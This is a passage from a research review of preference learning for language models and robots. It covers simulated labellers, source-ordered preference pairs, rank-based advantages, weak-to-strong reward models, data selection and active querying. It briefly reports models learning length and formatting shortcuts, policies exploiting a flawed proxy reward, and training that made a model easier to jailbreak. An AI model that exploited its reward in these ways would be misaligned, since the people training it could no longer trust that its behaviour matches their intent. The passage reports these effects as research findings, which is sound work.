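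Even a tenth of the labels is far more than people could supply. Eight trajectories form 28 pairs at each moment, so two million steps of LunarLander can require seven million labels, and 10% of that is 700,000. Ranking all eight trajectories would give the 28 labels in one answer, but training would still need at least 25,000 rankings. The result still shows that comparisons of nearby moments repeat much of the same information.

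### What simulated labellers cannot show

An experiment's result can depend heavily on the kind of errors its simulated labeller makes. When Yu flipped 25% of the LunarLander labels at random, the return of the version without a critic fell from 262 to 70. When errors were equally frequent but concentrated on near ties, the return fell only to 258. A researcher could present either experiment as a test of robustness to human error.

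A simulated labeller also bases its labels on the true reward. The human participants in the R4 study often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, so they were judging something the reward did not measure. Scoring the final policy by that reward cannot show whether the policy learned what the participants wanted.

The most important point for the dispute about rankings is that no format is harder for a program than another. Yu had two Google language models judge written descriptions of lunar landings by scoring each from 0 to 10, comparing two, or ranking a whole group. Scores put 55 to 57% of pairs in the right order, counting ties as half right, compared with 64 to 66% for rankings and direct comparisons. Nearly half of the pairs derived from scores were ties, because the models used a few scores very often. Ranking a group also covered many more pairs per request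 than comparing two descriptions. These figures somewhat understate the judges' accuracy, because the instructions did not mention that the true reward withholds its landing bonus from a lander that is standing still with its engines firing slightly.

Replacing the simulated labeller with one of these models also changed the outcome of training. Yu added a requirement that the lander finish on the left half of the pad. With perfect comparisons, 92% of attempts landed, but only 27% did with the language model's rankings, although the lander almost always finished on the left when it did not crash. Early in training, nearly every attempt ends in a crash, and the model could barely distinguish similar crashes.

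There is less evidence from people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors. The T-REX workers compared pairs of demonstrations but did not rank them, and the R4 participants gave ratings but no comparisons, so neither study can show which kind of feedback produces the better policy per hour of human work.

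## Language-model experiments that rank the sources instead of the answers

T-REX labelled a snippet of play by the rank of the game it came from, and the same shortcut works for text. A developer assumes that one language model writes better answers than another, has both answer every prompt, and always labels the stronger model's answer as preferred, so nobody has to read the answers. This one judgment can yield hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, though some of the labels will be wrong.

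ALMoST (2023) was an early method of this kind. It assumed that larger models with more and better examples in their prompts write better answers, and it trained a reward model on pairs labelled by that rule. The arithmetic experiment by Kim and colleagues also used information about the sources. The most thorough test so far is in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even if it already writes answers as good as the preferred one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

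### Learning from two weak models

In a small experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model learned from preference pairs whether to use more or fewer bold headings, but not how many to use. Llama 3.2 3B, an open model with three billion parameters, initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, and the average rose to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

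The main experiment used Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models. Its preference data starts from about 271,000 prompts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters answer them, and GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B model that the recipe trains, but replaced the answers and scores. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Removing duplicate prompts left about 265,000 pairs. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

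The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and following instructions. The 8B model scored 57.2 before preference training.

| Source of the answers | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Source of the labels | 8B model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B | 45.8 | Model size | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B and 1B | 55.5 | Model size | 61.1 |
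| Qwen 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | Model size | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Many models (Tülu 3) | Mostly much higher | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best source-ordered data matched the Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. On the other ten benchmarks, both averages are 66.1.

The third and fourth rows are the most direct evidence that the individual judgments were redundant, because they differ only in their labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its judgments did not improve the average score. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on truthfulness but worse on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues attribute the lower AlpacaEval 2 score to length. They note that judges like GPT-4o tend to favour longer answers, that the model trained on its labels wrote longer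 ones, and that AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

A control with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model only imitates the preferred answers, shows that the comparison matters more than the quality of those answers. Geng and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, removed answers from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Imitation lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In the Tülu setting, imitation helped only when the answers came from models stronger than the 8B model, and DPO with preferred answers from Qwen 3B helped more than imitating answers from Qwen 72B. However, the 8B model had already learned to imitate strong answers, so it may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

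### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues also trained the 8B model on answers from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 5 to measure the gap in quality between the models in a pair. The trained model's performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data also followed this trend. Its preferred answers averaged 4.44 and those from Qwen 3B averaged 3.98, but the gaps in both datasets were above that level, which may be why they worked equally well.

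Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the 8B model worse. As it trained on these pairs, the model became less likely to write either answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Ranking the sources correctly therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, and developers also need some idea of how far apart the sources are.

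The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training on pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on its original preference data raised it to 54.8.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, used here as a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each classifier is an arrow $\theta$ in $d$ dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and that of a perfect classifier, $\theta^*$. At 36° it is right 80% of the time, and at 90° it does no better than guessing. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

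$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The better teacher's arrow lies closer to $\theta^*$, so this difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ even if the student is already better than both teachers. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. In many dimensions, these errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own, so a small step in this direction improves the student overall. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help.

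The improvement under the theorem may be small. If the errors of the student and both teachers in this example are unrelated, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. Training far beyond that point would lower it to about 57%, which is worse than either teacher. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, they largely cancel in the difference, and the student could reach about 87%. This may be a reason to choose two models from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did, but language models are far more complicated than this classifier.

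### Errors that average out

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are random. Suppose the stronger source gives the better answer in only 70% of pairs, and the exceptions are random. Then 70% of the labels push the model in the right direction and 30% push it in the wrong one, so the average signal is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ times as strong as with perfect labels. The random variation in an average over $n$ pairs shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making up for the weaker signal takes $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many pairs, or 62,500 instead of 10,000.

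If GPT-4o's judgments were always right, the size rule, which agrees with them 80.5% of the time, would need only 2.7 times as many pairs as error-free labels would. Extra pairs take computation but no one's time, so a developer can often tolerate random errors. Geng and colleagues kept all their pairs instead of selecting the best ones.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose the stronger source writes the better answer in 70% of pairs but the longer answer in 82%. A model that judged quality perfectly would agree with 70% of the labels, while one that always preferred the longer answer would agree with 82%. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours length. More pairs from the same two sources would only strengthen the evidence for preferring length.

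Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this effect. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a bulleted list, and suppose it appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred source's answers and $p_r$ of the other's. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or neither does, can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

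$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, lists alone identify the source with 75% accuracy, however large the dataset is. The problem can remain even when the overall rates are equal. The first model might use more lists for mathematics and the second more for general conversation, and a language model can detect the topic and apply a different shortcut to each.

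Curci and colleagues tested source-ordered data using the prompts from an existing dataset, in which many models had written the answers and a language model had judged them. They had pairs of models answer the prompts again and always labeled the larger model's answer as the better one. They then trained six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of data and tested them on seven benchmarks. All six improved on average with the judged data. With pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved much less than with the judged data. Other pairs of sources gave similar results. For a seventh model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged data raised the average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while source-ordered data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over the pairs of sources.

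The 82% in the example above is a real figure. Qwen3 4B gave a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in that share of pairs. Gemma 2 27B gave a longer answer than Gemma 2 9B in 87% of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the original judged data. But length cannot be the only cause of the poor results, because pairs from OLMo2 7B and 1B also gave poor results, although the preferred answer was longer in only 48% of them. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, in answers to mathematics problems. Using formatting alone, a simple classifier separated preferred from rejected answers with a score of 83% for one pair of sources and 100% for another, where 50% is chance.

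Models trained on the source-ordered labels had about 27% higher training accuracy than models trained on the judged data, but did worse on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models learned shortcuts. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two datasets contain different answers, and a large difference in quality would also make labels easy to learn. The researchers did not remove the shortcuts and retrain, since the relevant features vary by topic and are hard to list in advance.

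The researchers instead used more sources, sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drawing the two answers in each pair from different tiers, still without a judge. A habit of one model then appears sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it predicts the label less well. The table gives the average change in benchmark score after training.

| Trained model | Two sources | Nine sources |
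|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models improved more with nine sources, but still much less than with the judged data. Using more sources also cannot remove a trait that better models share. If better models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label in any mixture of sources.

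These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, but the two studies used different sources, starting models and prompts. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a preference for longer answers would not explain the labels. Curci and colleagues also changed the answers and the labels together, so their comparison cannot show which caused the difference. When Geng and colleagues changed only the labels, the result stayed almost the same. Together, the studies suggest that the variety of the answers may matter more than who judges them, though nobody has tested this in Curci and colleagues' setting by having a judge relabel the answers of a single pair of models.

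### A stronger model's labels are not people's preferences

The Tülu 3 labels came from GPT-4o, so the delta learning study compared a cheap substitute for human judgment with a more expensive one. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Even if that figure held for their data, the size rule could agree with people anywhere from about 45% to 85% of the time, depending on how many mistakes it shared with GPT-4o. The figure would be 59% if the rule's disagreements with GPT-4o were independent of GPT-4o's disagreements with people.

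The benchmarks share this limitation, since most of them have answers that a program can check. Larger models in a family usually do better on mathematics and coding, so model size is a sensible guide to quality on those tasks. Geng and colleagues did not test whether model size could replace people's judgments of tone, tact or contested advice. People may disagree about these, and a larger model's answers may not match a particular group's preferences.

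A single ranking of models can also be right for some qualities and wrong for another. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.6 and the smaller 1.5B model averaged 71.1. Preferring the 3B model's answers therefore favoured the source that was easier to jailbreak. Training the 8B model on these pairs lowered its average from 90.1 to 74.7, while training it on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The order of the sources is only part of the explanation, because training on Llama pairs also lowered the average, to 82.0, even though the preferred Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the other.

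The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), confirms that source ordering supplied preference data for OLMo 3, a released family of open language models. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones. For the Instruct models, they combined source-ordered pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model and controlled for length. According to Curci and colleagues, the OLMo 3 results show that the two kinds of pairs complement each other.

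However, the OLMo 3 data does not test the claim that weak answers are enough, because Qwen3 32B is a strong source. The developers say even their own 32B Think model only narrows the gap to it. Their choice supports ordering answers by source, but a developer without access to such a strong model could not do the same.

### Keeping only the ranks of the scores

Labelling by source removes detail from the training data, while *GOPO* removes it later, during policy training. It modifies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. GOPO instead ranks the answers by score and gives them evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst.

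| Score from the reward model | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.2 | −0.46 | 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.51 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | −2 |

In this example, GRPO encourages only the best answer and treats the other four almost alike. GOPO also encourages the second-best answer and strongly discourages the last, although the scores of those two differ by only 0.3. This helps if the reward model scored the best answer too high but ranked the others correctly, and hurts if the best answer really is much better or the small differences are noise.

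The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained on summarization and general conversation with eight answers per prompt. At the end of training, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's answers to GRPO's about 54% of the time on average, with a range of 49% to 59% depending on the model, the task and how randomly the models chose their words. GOPO also reached GRPO's best average reward on held-out prompts in about half as many training steps. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as avoiding commas, GOPO reached higher scores earlier than GRPO.

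Some of this speed may come from larger steps rather than from ranks. With eight answers, the mean square of GOPO's advantages is 1.7 times that of GRPO's, so GOPO takes larger steps at the same learning rate. Its policies also moved away from the starting model faster. A test that gave both methods steps of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

GOPO does not reduce the number of human judgments either, because its ranks come from a reward model already trained on many pairwise comparisons. The results also don't contradict the earlier argument that preference strength matters when a model must trade one prompt against another, because both methods discard most of the difference in importance between prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, so a 10-point improvement on a question about a drug dose can get the same advantage as a 1-point improvement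 on a birthday poem. The comparison tests only whether the spacing of scores within a prompt helps, and it suggests that this spacing, as current reward models estimate it, helps little.

### Cheap labels on unfamiliar data

A reward model trained on cheap labels can perform well on familiar examples but fail on unfamiliar ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The weaker model, called the teacher, judges each pair of answers instead of ranking their sources, but the approach raises the same question of how much a stronger model can learn from cheap labels.

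The experiment used three preference datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each dataset, a teacher model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters trained on half the training data with the original labels, then relabelled the other half. A student model with 8 billion parameters then trained only on the teacher's labels. Le and colleagues tested the student on new pairs from the same dataset and on the two other datasets in the same category. The table shows the results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with the last row added for comparison.

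| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B teacher, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| 8B student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 8B model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| 8B model trained on the tested dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The student beats its teacher on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it is right only 54.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Both datasets are meant to measure helpfulness, but HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts and answers, and its annotators followed a different procedure.

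Le and colleagues conclude that success on familiar data overstates how reliable these students are. It does overstate their accuracy, but not their advantage over their teachers. Across all the datasets and both model families, students trained in this basic way beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar data. Their average lead was 2.4 points on unfamiliar data and 1.2 points on familiar data.

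Most of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar data came from the change of dataset. On average, the students were 6.4 points less accurate than an 8B model trained on the tested dataset's own labels. An 8B model trained on the original labels of the student's dataset was still 5.2 points less accurate than that model, so replacing the teacher's weaker labels with the original ones would have closed only 1.2 points of the gap, less than a fifth.

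Le and colleagues reduced the gap to 5.5 points without new labels by adding a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before this training. The penalty did not help everywhere, including in one of the hardest cases, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. Without the penalty, that student did about as well as its teacher, but with it the student did 2.6 points worse than the teacher.

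## Experiments that remove comparisons

The most direct way to test whether comparisons are redundant is to remove some from a preference dataset and train again. Removing a comparison may do no harm because other comparisons imply its result, because the dataset contains many similar pairs, or because the same information is available elsewhere, such as in a reward model trained earlier. The reason matters to a developer who hopes to collect fewer judgments, because an earlier reward model can supply the missing information only if someone has already paid to train one.

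### Comparisons that others imply

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when it was trained on shuffled pairs, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the data trained the model on each answer eight times. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and the eight pairs of neighbouring answers determine the order of the other 28.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive such pairs deliberately. In ordinary pairwise comparison, every question shows two new trajectories, so transitivity has nothing to work on. Their method, SeqRank, shows one new trajectory and one that the judge has already seen. It has two versions:

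- Sequential pairwise comparison sets each new trajectory against the one before it.
- Root pairwise comparison sets each new trajectory against the best one so far.

In the paper's example, the judge sees ten trajectories with true rewards of, in order, 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both versions take nine answers. In the sequential version, the rewards fall from 8 to 6, 4 and 3, so three answers rank four trajectories and give six labelled pairs. The rise from 3 to 7, 9 and 10 gives six more, and the other three answers give one pair each, for a total of 15. In the root version, 5 beats 2 and 1, and then 8 beats 5, which implies that 8 also beats 2 and 1. This version produces 26 labelled pairs.

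That order is unusually favorable. Hwang and colleagues prove that, with trajectories in random order and a judge who never errs, a long series yields an average of 1.392 pairs per answer in the sequential version and 2 in the root version. These averages correspond to the reported efficiency gains of 39.2% and 100%. The gains measure extra labels per answer, and they don't imply that half as many answers would train the reward model equally well.

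Root answers contain less information than ordinary ones. The twentieth question is whether the 21st trajectory is the best so far, which has a 1 in 21 chance of being true, so the answer is nearly certain in advance. Twenty root answers produce about 35 labelled pairs but give only about 10 bits of information about the order of the trajectories, compared with 20 bits from twenty separate random pairs.

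The root version nevertheless did best in the experiments. In the simulated tasks, each method got the same number of answers from a simulated labeller that never made mistakes, with ten training runs per task.

| Test | Ordinary pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, five locomotion tasks | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Average success, six manipulation tasks | 66% | 67% | 82% |
| Success of a real robot arm at placing a block | 34% | 41% | 51% |
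| Satisfaction of human users, from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Nearly two thirds of the root version's gain in locomotion came from a single task, making a four-legged robot walk. Derived labels probably don't fully explain the root version's advantage, because the sequential version also derives labels but hardly improved on ordinary pairs in manipulation. The root version also changes which trajectories the judge sees by always showing the best behaviour so far, which may help because the policy has to learn good behaviour.

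Five people also trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers, and training with the root version earned 47.7% more reward than training with ordinary pairs. Users said it was convenient to compare each new trajectory with their favourite. But one careless answer, such as preferring a poor new trajectory to the current best, can again make several derived labels wrong.

### Training on a tenth of a dataset

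Transitivity can explain little of the redundancy in most language-model data, where each answer usually appears in only one pair. Different pairs may still give a reward model the same information. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing shares of four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. About 10,000 pairs, or a tenth of a dataset, were usually enough, and adding more sometimes lowered the score. On new pairs from the same dataset, however, accuracy kept rising slowly with more data. The content of the data mattered more than the amount, since 10,000 pairs from one safety dataset did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

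When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. RewardBench measures only accuracy, so it would not detect a similar drop in confidence in a reward model trained on a subset of the comparisons.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained reward models on either a random tenth of each dataset or the tenth they considered hardest. They measured difficulty with a language model that had already been trained with DPO. An answer has a high implicit reward if DPO made it much more probable. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's implicit reward from the chosen answer's, and they kept the tenth of the pairs with the lowest differences. The table gives the reward models' RewardBench scores.

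| Dataset | Source of labels | Random 10% | Chosen 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People | 68.0% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| SHP | People | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Automatic | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | Automatic | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Skywork | Automatic | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% |

On Anthropic's human data, discarding 90% of the pairs at random lowered performance by 3.1 points. Choosing the remaining 10% carefully recovered 2.5 of those points.

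The loss from removing comparisons almost disappeared when Qi and colleagues trained a policy instead of a reward model. They ran DPO on four of the datasets, all but Anthropic's, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model averaged 2.6%, the models trained on all pairs averaged 18.3%, and those trained on a random tenth of the pairs averaged 18.1%. By this measure, the other nine tenths of the comparisons were almost entirely redundant.

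Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, got a different result on the same benchmark. They trained Llama 3 8B on 6,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback, about a tenth of the dataset. Its win rate rose from 9.6% to only 12.3%, while training on all pairs raised it to 17.3%. The random tenth also did worse than the full set with a second starting model and a second version of the dataset. But each model made two passes over its data, so the models with a tenth of the pairs also took a tenth of the training steps. Some of the shortfall may come from too little training rather than too few comparisons. In another test with a smaller model, 2,000 random pairs did better than the full dataset on two of three tasks.

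### Easy and hard pairs

Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest reward gap, and Deng and colleagues keep those with the largest. Both choices have sound arguments behind them, and both groups report that training on the tenth of the data they select often works better than training on all of it.

The argument for hard pairs is that they change the model more. The loss gradient is 0.5 for a pair to which the model gives even odds and near zero for one it already predicts with confidence.

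The argument for easy pairs is that their labels are more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better answer 55% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.2, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Suppose an untrained reward model gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each label then produces a gradient of size 0.5 on the reward difference, but 45% of the labels on the close pair move it in the wrong direction. The average gradient in the right direction is 0.05 for the close pair and 0.45 for the distant one. Deng and colleagues show that label noise shrinks the learned weights towards zero, and that selecting pairs with large reward gaps counteracts this.

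Each argument can hold at a different stage of training. Early in training, a model learns most from clear examples. Once it predicts those correctly, it learns little more from them, and its remaining errors are mostly in close pairs.

A pair may be "hard" because the answers are about equally good or because the label contradicts the selector. Qi and colleagues rank the pairs by the signed gap, so the pairs in which the selector scores the rejected answer higher come first. Some of these labels are probably wrong, and only the others, which correct the selector's mistakes, are useful.

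Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit gaps and got a win rate of 37%, against 83% for random pairs and 90% for the pairs with the most positive gaps. The choice of selector may explain why this conflicts with the results of Qi and colleagues. Deng and colleagues trained their selector on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a label that contradicts it is unusual for that dataset and more likely to be a mistake. Qi and colleagues used a finished model from elsewhere, whose rankings may differ from a dataset's labels for many other reasons.

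The size of the subset may matter too. In SHP, the hardest 5% of pairs gave a RewardBench score of 62.8%, while the hardest 10% gave 70.6% and the hardest 15% gave 71.1%. The drop at 5% may occur because wrong labels are concentrated among the very hardest pairs, but it could also come from having half as much data as the 10% subset.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separated difficulty from these other factors by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. The gap between two answers is then known, so a close pair can't be confused with a mislabelled one. Easier pairs consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the pairs often worked as well as or better than training on all of them.

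This is the best evidence on difficulty itself, and it favours easy pairs. But close pairs can still be useful. Training on the hard tenth that Qi and colleagues chose from the Skywork data gave 77.9% accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, compared with 68.9% for the full dataset and 64.3% for a random tenth.

### The selector's own knowledge

A chosen subset that matches the full dataset seems to show that the other comparisons were redundant. But the selectors in these studies had learned from preferences themselves. Deng and colleagues score each pair with a published reward model and with a small DPO-trained model, and turn each score into a probability that the label is right. They combine two such probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ as

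$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both sources give 0.9, the combined result is 0.99, but if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5. The method keeps the pairs with the highest results. These are the pairs whose labels agree with earlier preference data, so the new model benefits from judgments that are not in its training set.

Choosing which 6,000 of 60,000 pairs to keep can convey up to about 28,000 bits, while the 6,000 labels themselves convey at most 6,000. Most of the 28,000 bits surely have nothing to do with preferences, but there is ample room for the choice to convey the selector's information about them. A random subset conveys none of that information, so it is the cleaner test of whether the discarded comparisons were needed.

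These selectors also don't reduce the number of human judgments. The signed gap depends on which answer the judge preferred, so people must label every pair before the program discards 90% of them. The method saves computation, but less than 90% of it, because the selector has to score every answer. On Skywork, selecting a tenth of the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

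Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a criterion that a developer could apply before collecting labels. For each prompt, the language model writes five answers, and an existing reward model predicts how likely each answer is to beat each of the others. The preference variance of the prompt is the variance of these probabilities,

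$$\mathrm{PVar}(x)=\mathrm{Var}_{i \neq j}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)\big].$$

It is near zero for a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", where the answers are all similar, and higher for "How to hack a computer?", where some answers comply and others refuse. The maximum is 0.25.

Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Prompts with low variance therefore cannot change the model much. The bound is loose, since cutting the variance to an eighth only halves the bound. It also doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high variance is useful.

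In their best-known test, training on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They describe the labels as human annotations, but Qi and colleagues list UltraFeedback as synthetic data with automatic scores. The test also had no random tenth for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the selection. In the tests that included random subsets, each half the size of the dataset, the half with the highest variance beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The random half beat the half with the lowest variance by less than a point, so even the least promising prompts were nearly as useful as average ones.

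### Asking only the useful questions

Active querying uses earlier answers to choose which pairs people compare next. This can save human judgments, unlike removing pairs that have already been labelled.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, let the language model that they are training do the choosing. In each round, the current model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. The method selects 50 for labelling and trains on them with DPO. It picks the pair with the largest value of

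$$\big\|\nabla r(x,y_1)-\nabla r(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $r$ is the model's implicit reward and the gradients show how its parameters would have to change to raise the reward of each answer. The matrix $V$ records the gradient differences of the pairs selected so far. A pair gets a low value if training on it would change the model in much the same way as earlier pairs did, which is a practical definition of redundancy.

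Across three language models and two datasets, this method generally led to higher rewards than random choice for the same number of labels, although the methods performed about equally with Llama 2 on summaries. A rival method based on differences in estimated reward did worse than random choice with Llama 2, so active selection does not always help. A reward model trained on human preferences, rather than people, supplied the labels in these experiments. It also scored the final answers, which may favour methods that learn its biases.

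Lin and colleagues also found that the value of a comparison depends on the model being trained. They trained two versions of Gemma 2B to follow instructions, using different parts of the same data, and then ran DPO on three preference datasets. The dataset that gave the second version its highest win rate gave the first version its lowest. A comparison that is redundant for one model may therefore still be useful for training another.

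In control tasks, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the question whose answer should reveal most about the reward. The learner keeps a range of candidate reward models that fit the answers so far. The expected information from asking about a pair is

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$ across all candidates, and the second term is the average uncertainty within each candidate $\theta$. Suppose there are two candidates. If one is 99% sure that the judge will prefer $A$ and the other is 99% sure of $B$, the answer is worth 0.92 bits. If both give $A$ a 50% chance, the question is just as hard to predict, but the answer is worth nothing. This is another reason why a small reward gap is an unreliable sign of a useful pair.

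Keeping track of the candidates is difficult because a network with a million parameters would need a table of a trillion numbers to describe how uncertainties about its parameters are related. Zhou and Biyik instead let the parameters vary only along a small number of directions, which they find from a short initial training run or choose at random. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as measurements arrive, then adjusts the range of candidates after each answer. They report that the method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, often needed fewer, and ran much faster. The learned rewards led to policies about as good as those from the other methods.

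A developer may also have a proxy reward, a rough reward written by hand, and use comparisons only to learn a correction that is added to it. For example, a walking robot's proxy might reward speed and ignore falls. When the faster run is also the better one, the proxy already predicts the judge's answer, so the comparison adds almost no information. Most comparisons are redundant in this way, and a few pairs in which the faster run ends in a fall could be enough to correct the proxy. But the developer has to find those pairs, and a flaw may appear only after the policy has learned to exploit it.

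### Cases that the benchmarks miss

A subset can nearly match the full dataset's overall score on a benchmark and still do much worse on one kind of question. A reward model trained on all the Skywork pairs got 83.5% of RewardBench's reasoning questions right. Qi and colleagues tried five ways of picking a tenth of the data, including random choice, and reasoning accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% with every one. Their own method still came within 2.2 points of the full dataset's overall score because it did better on the other kinds of question.

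RewardBench detected this loss because it tests reasoning separately, but rarer kinds of request can disappear from the data without affecting the score. If a kind of request occurs once in 10,000 pairs, a dataset of 60,000 pairs contains about six examples, and a random tenth of the dataset has a 53% chance of containing none. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions, so it would probably not include such a request either.

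## Experiments that add the strength of a preference

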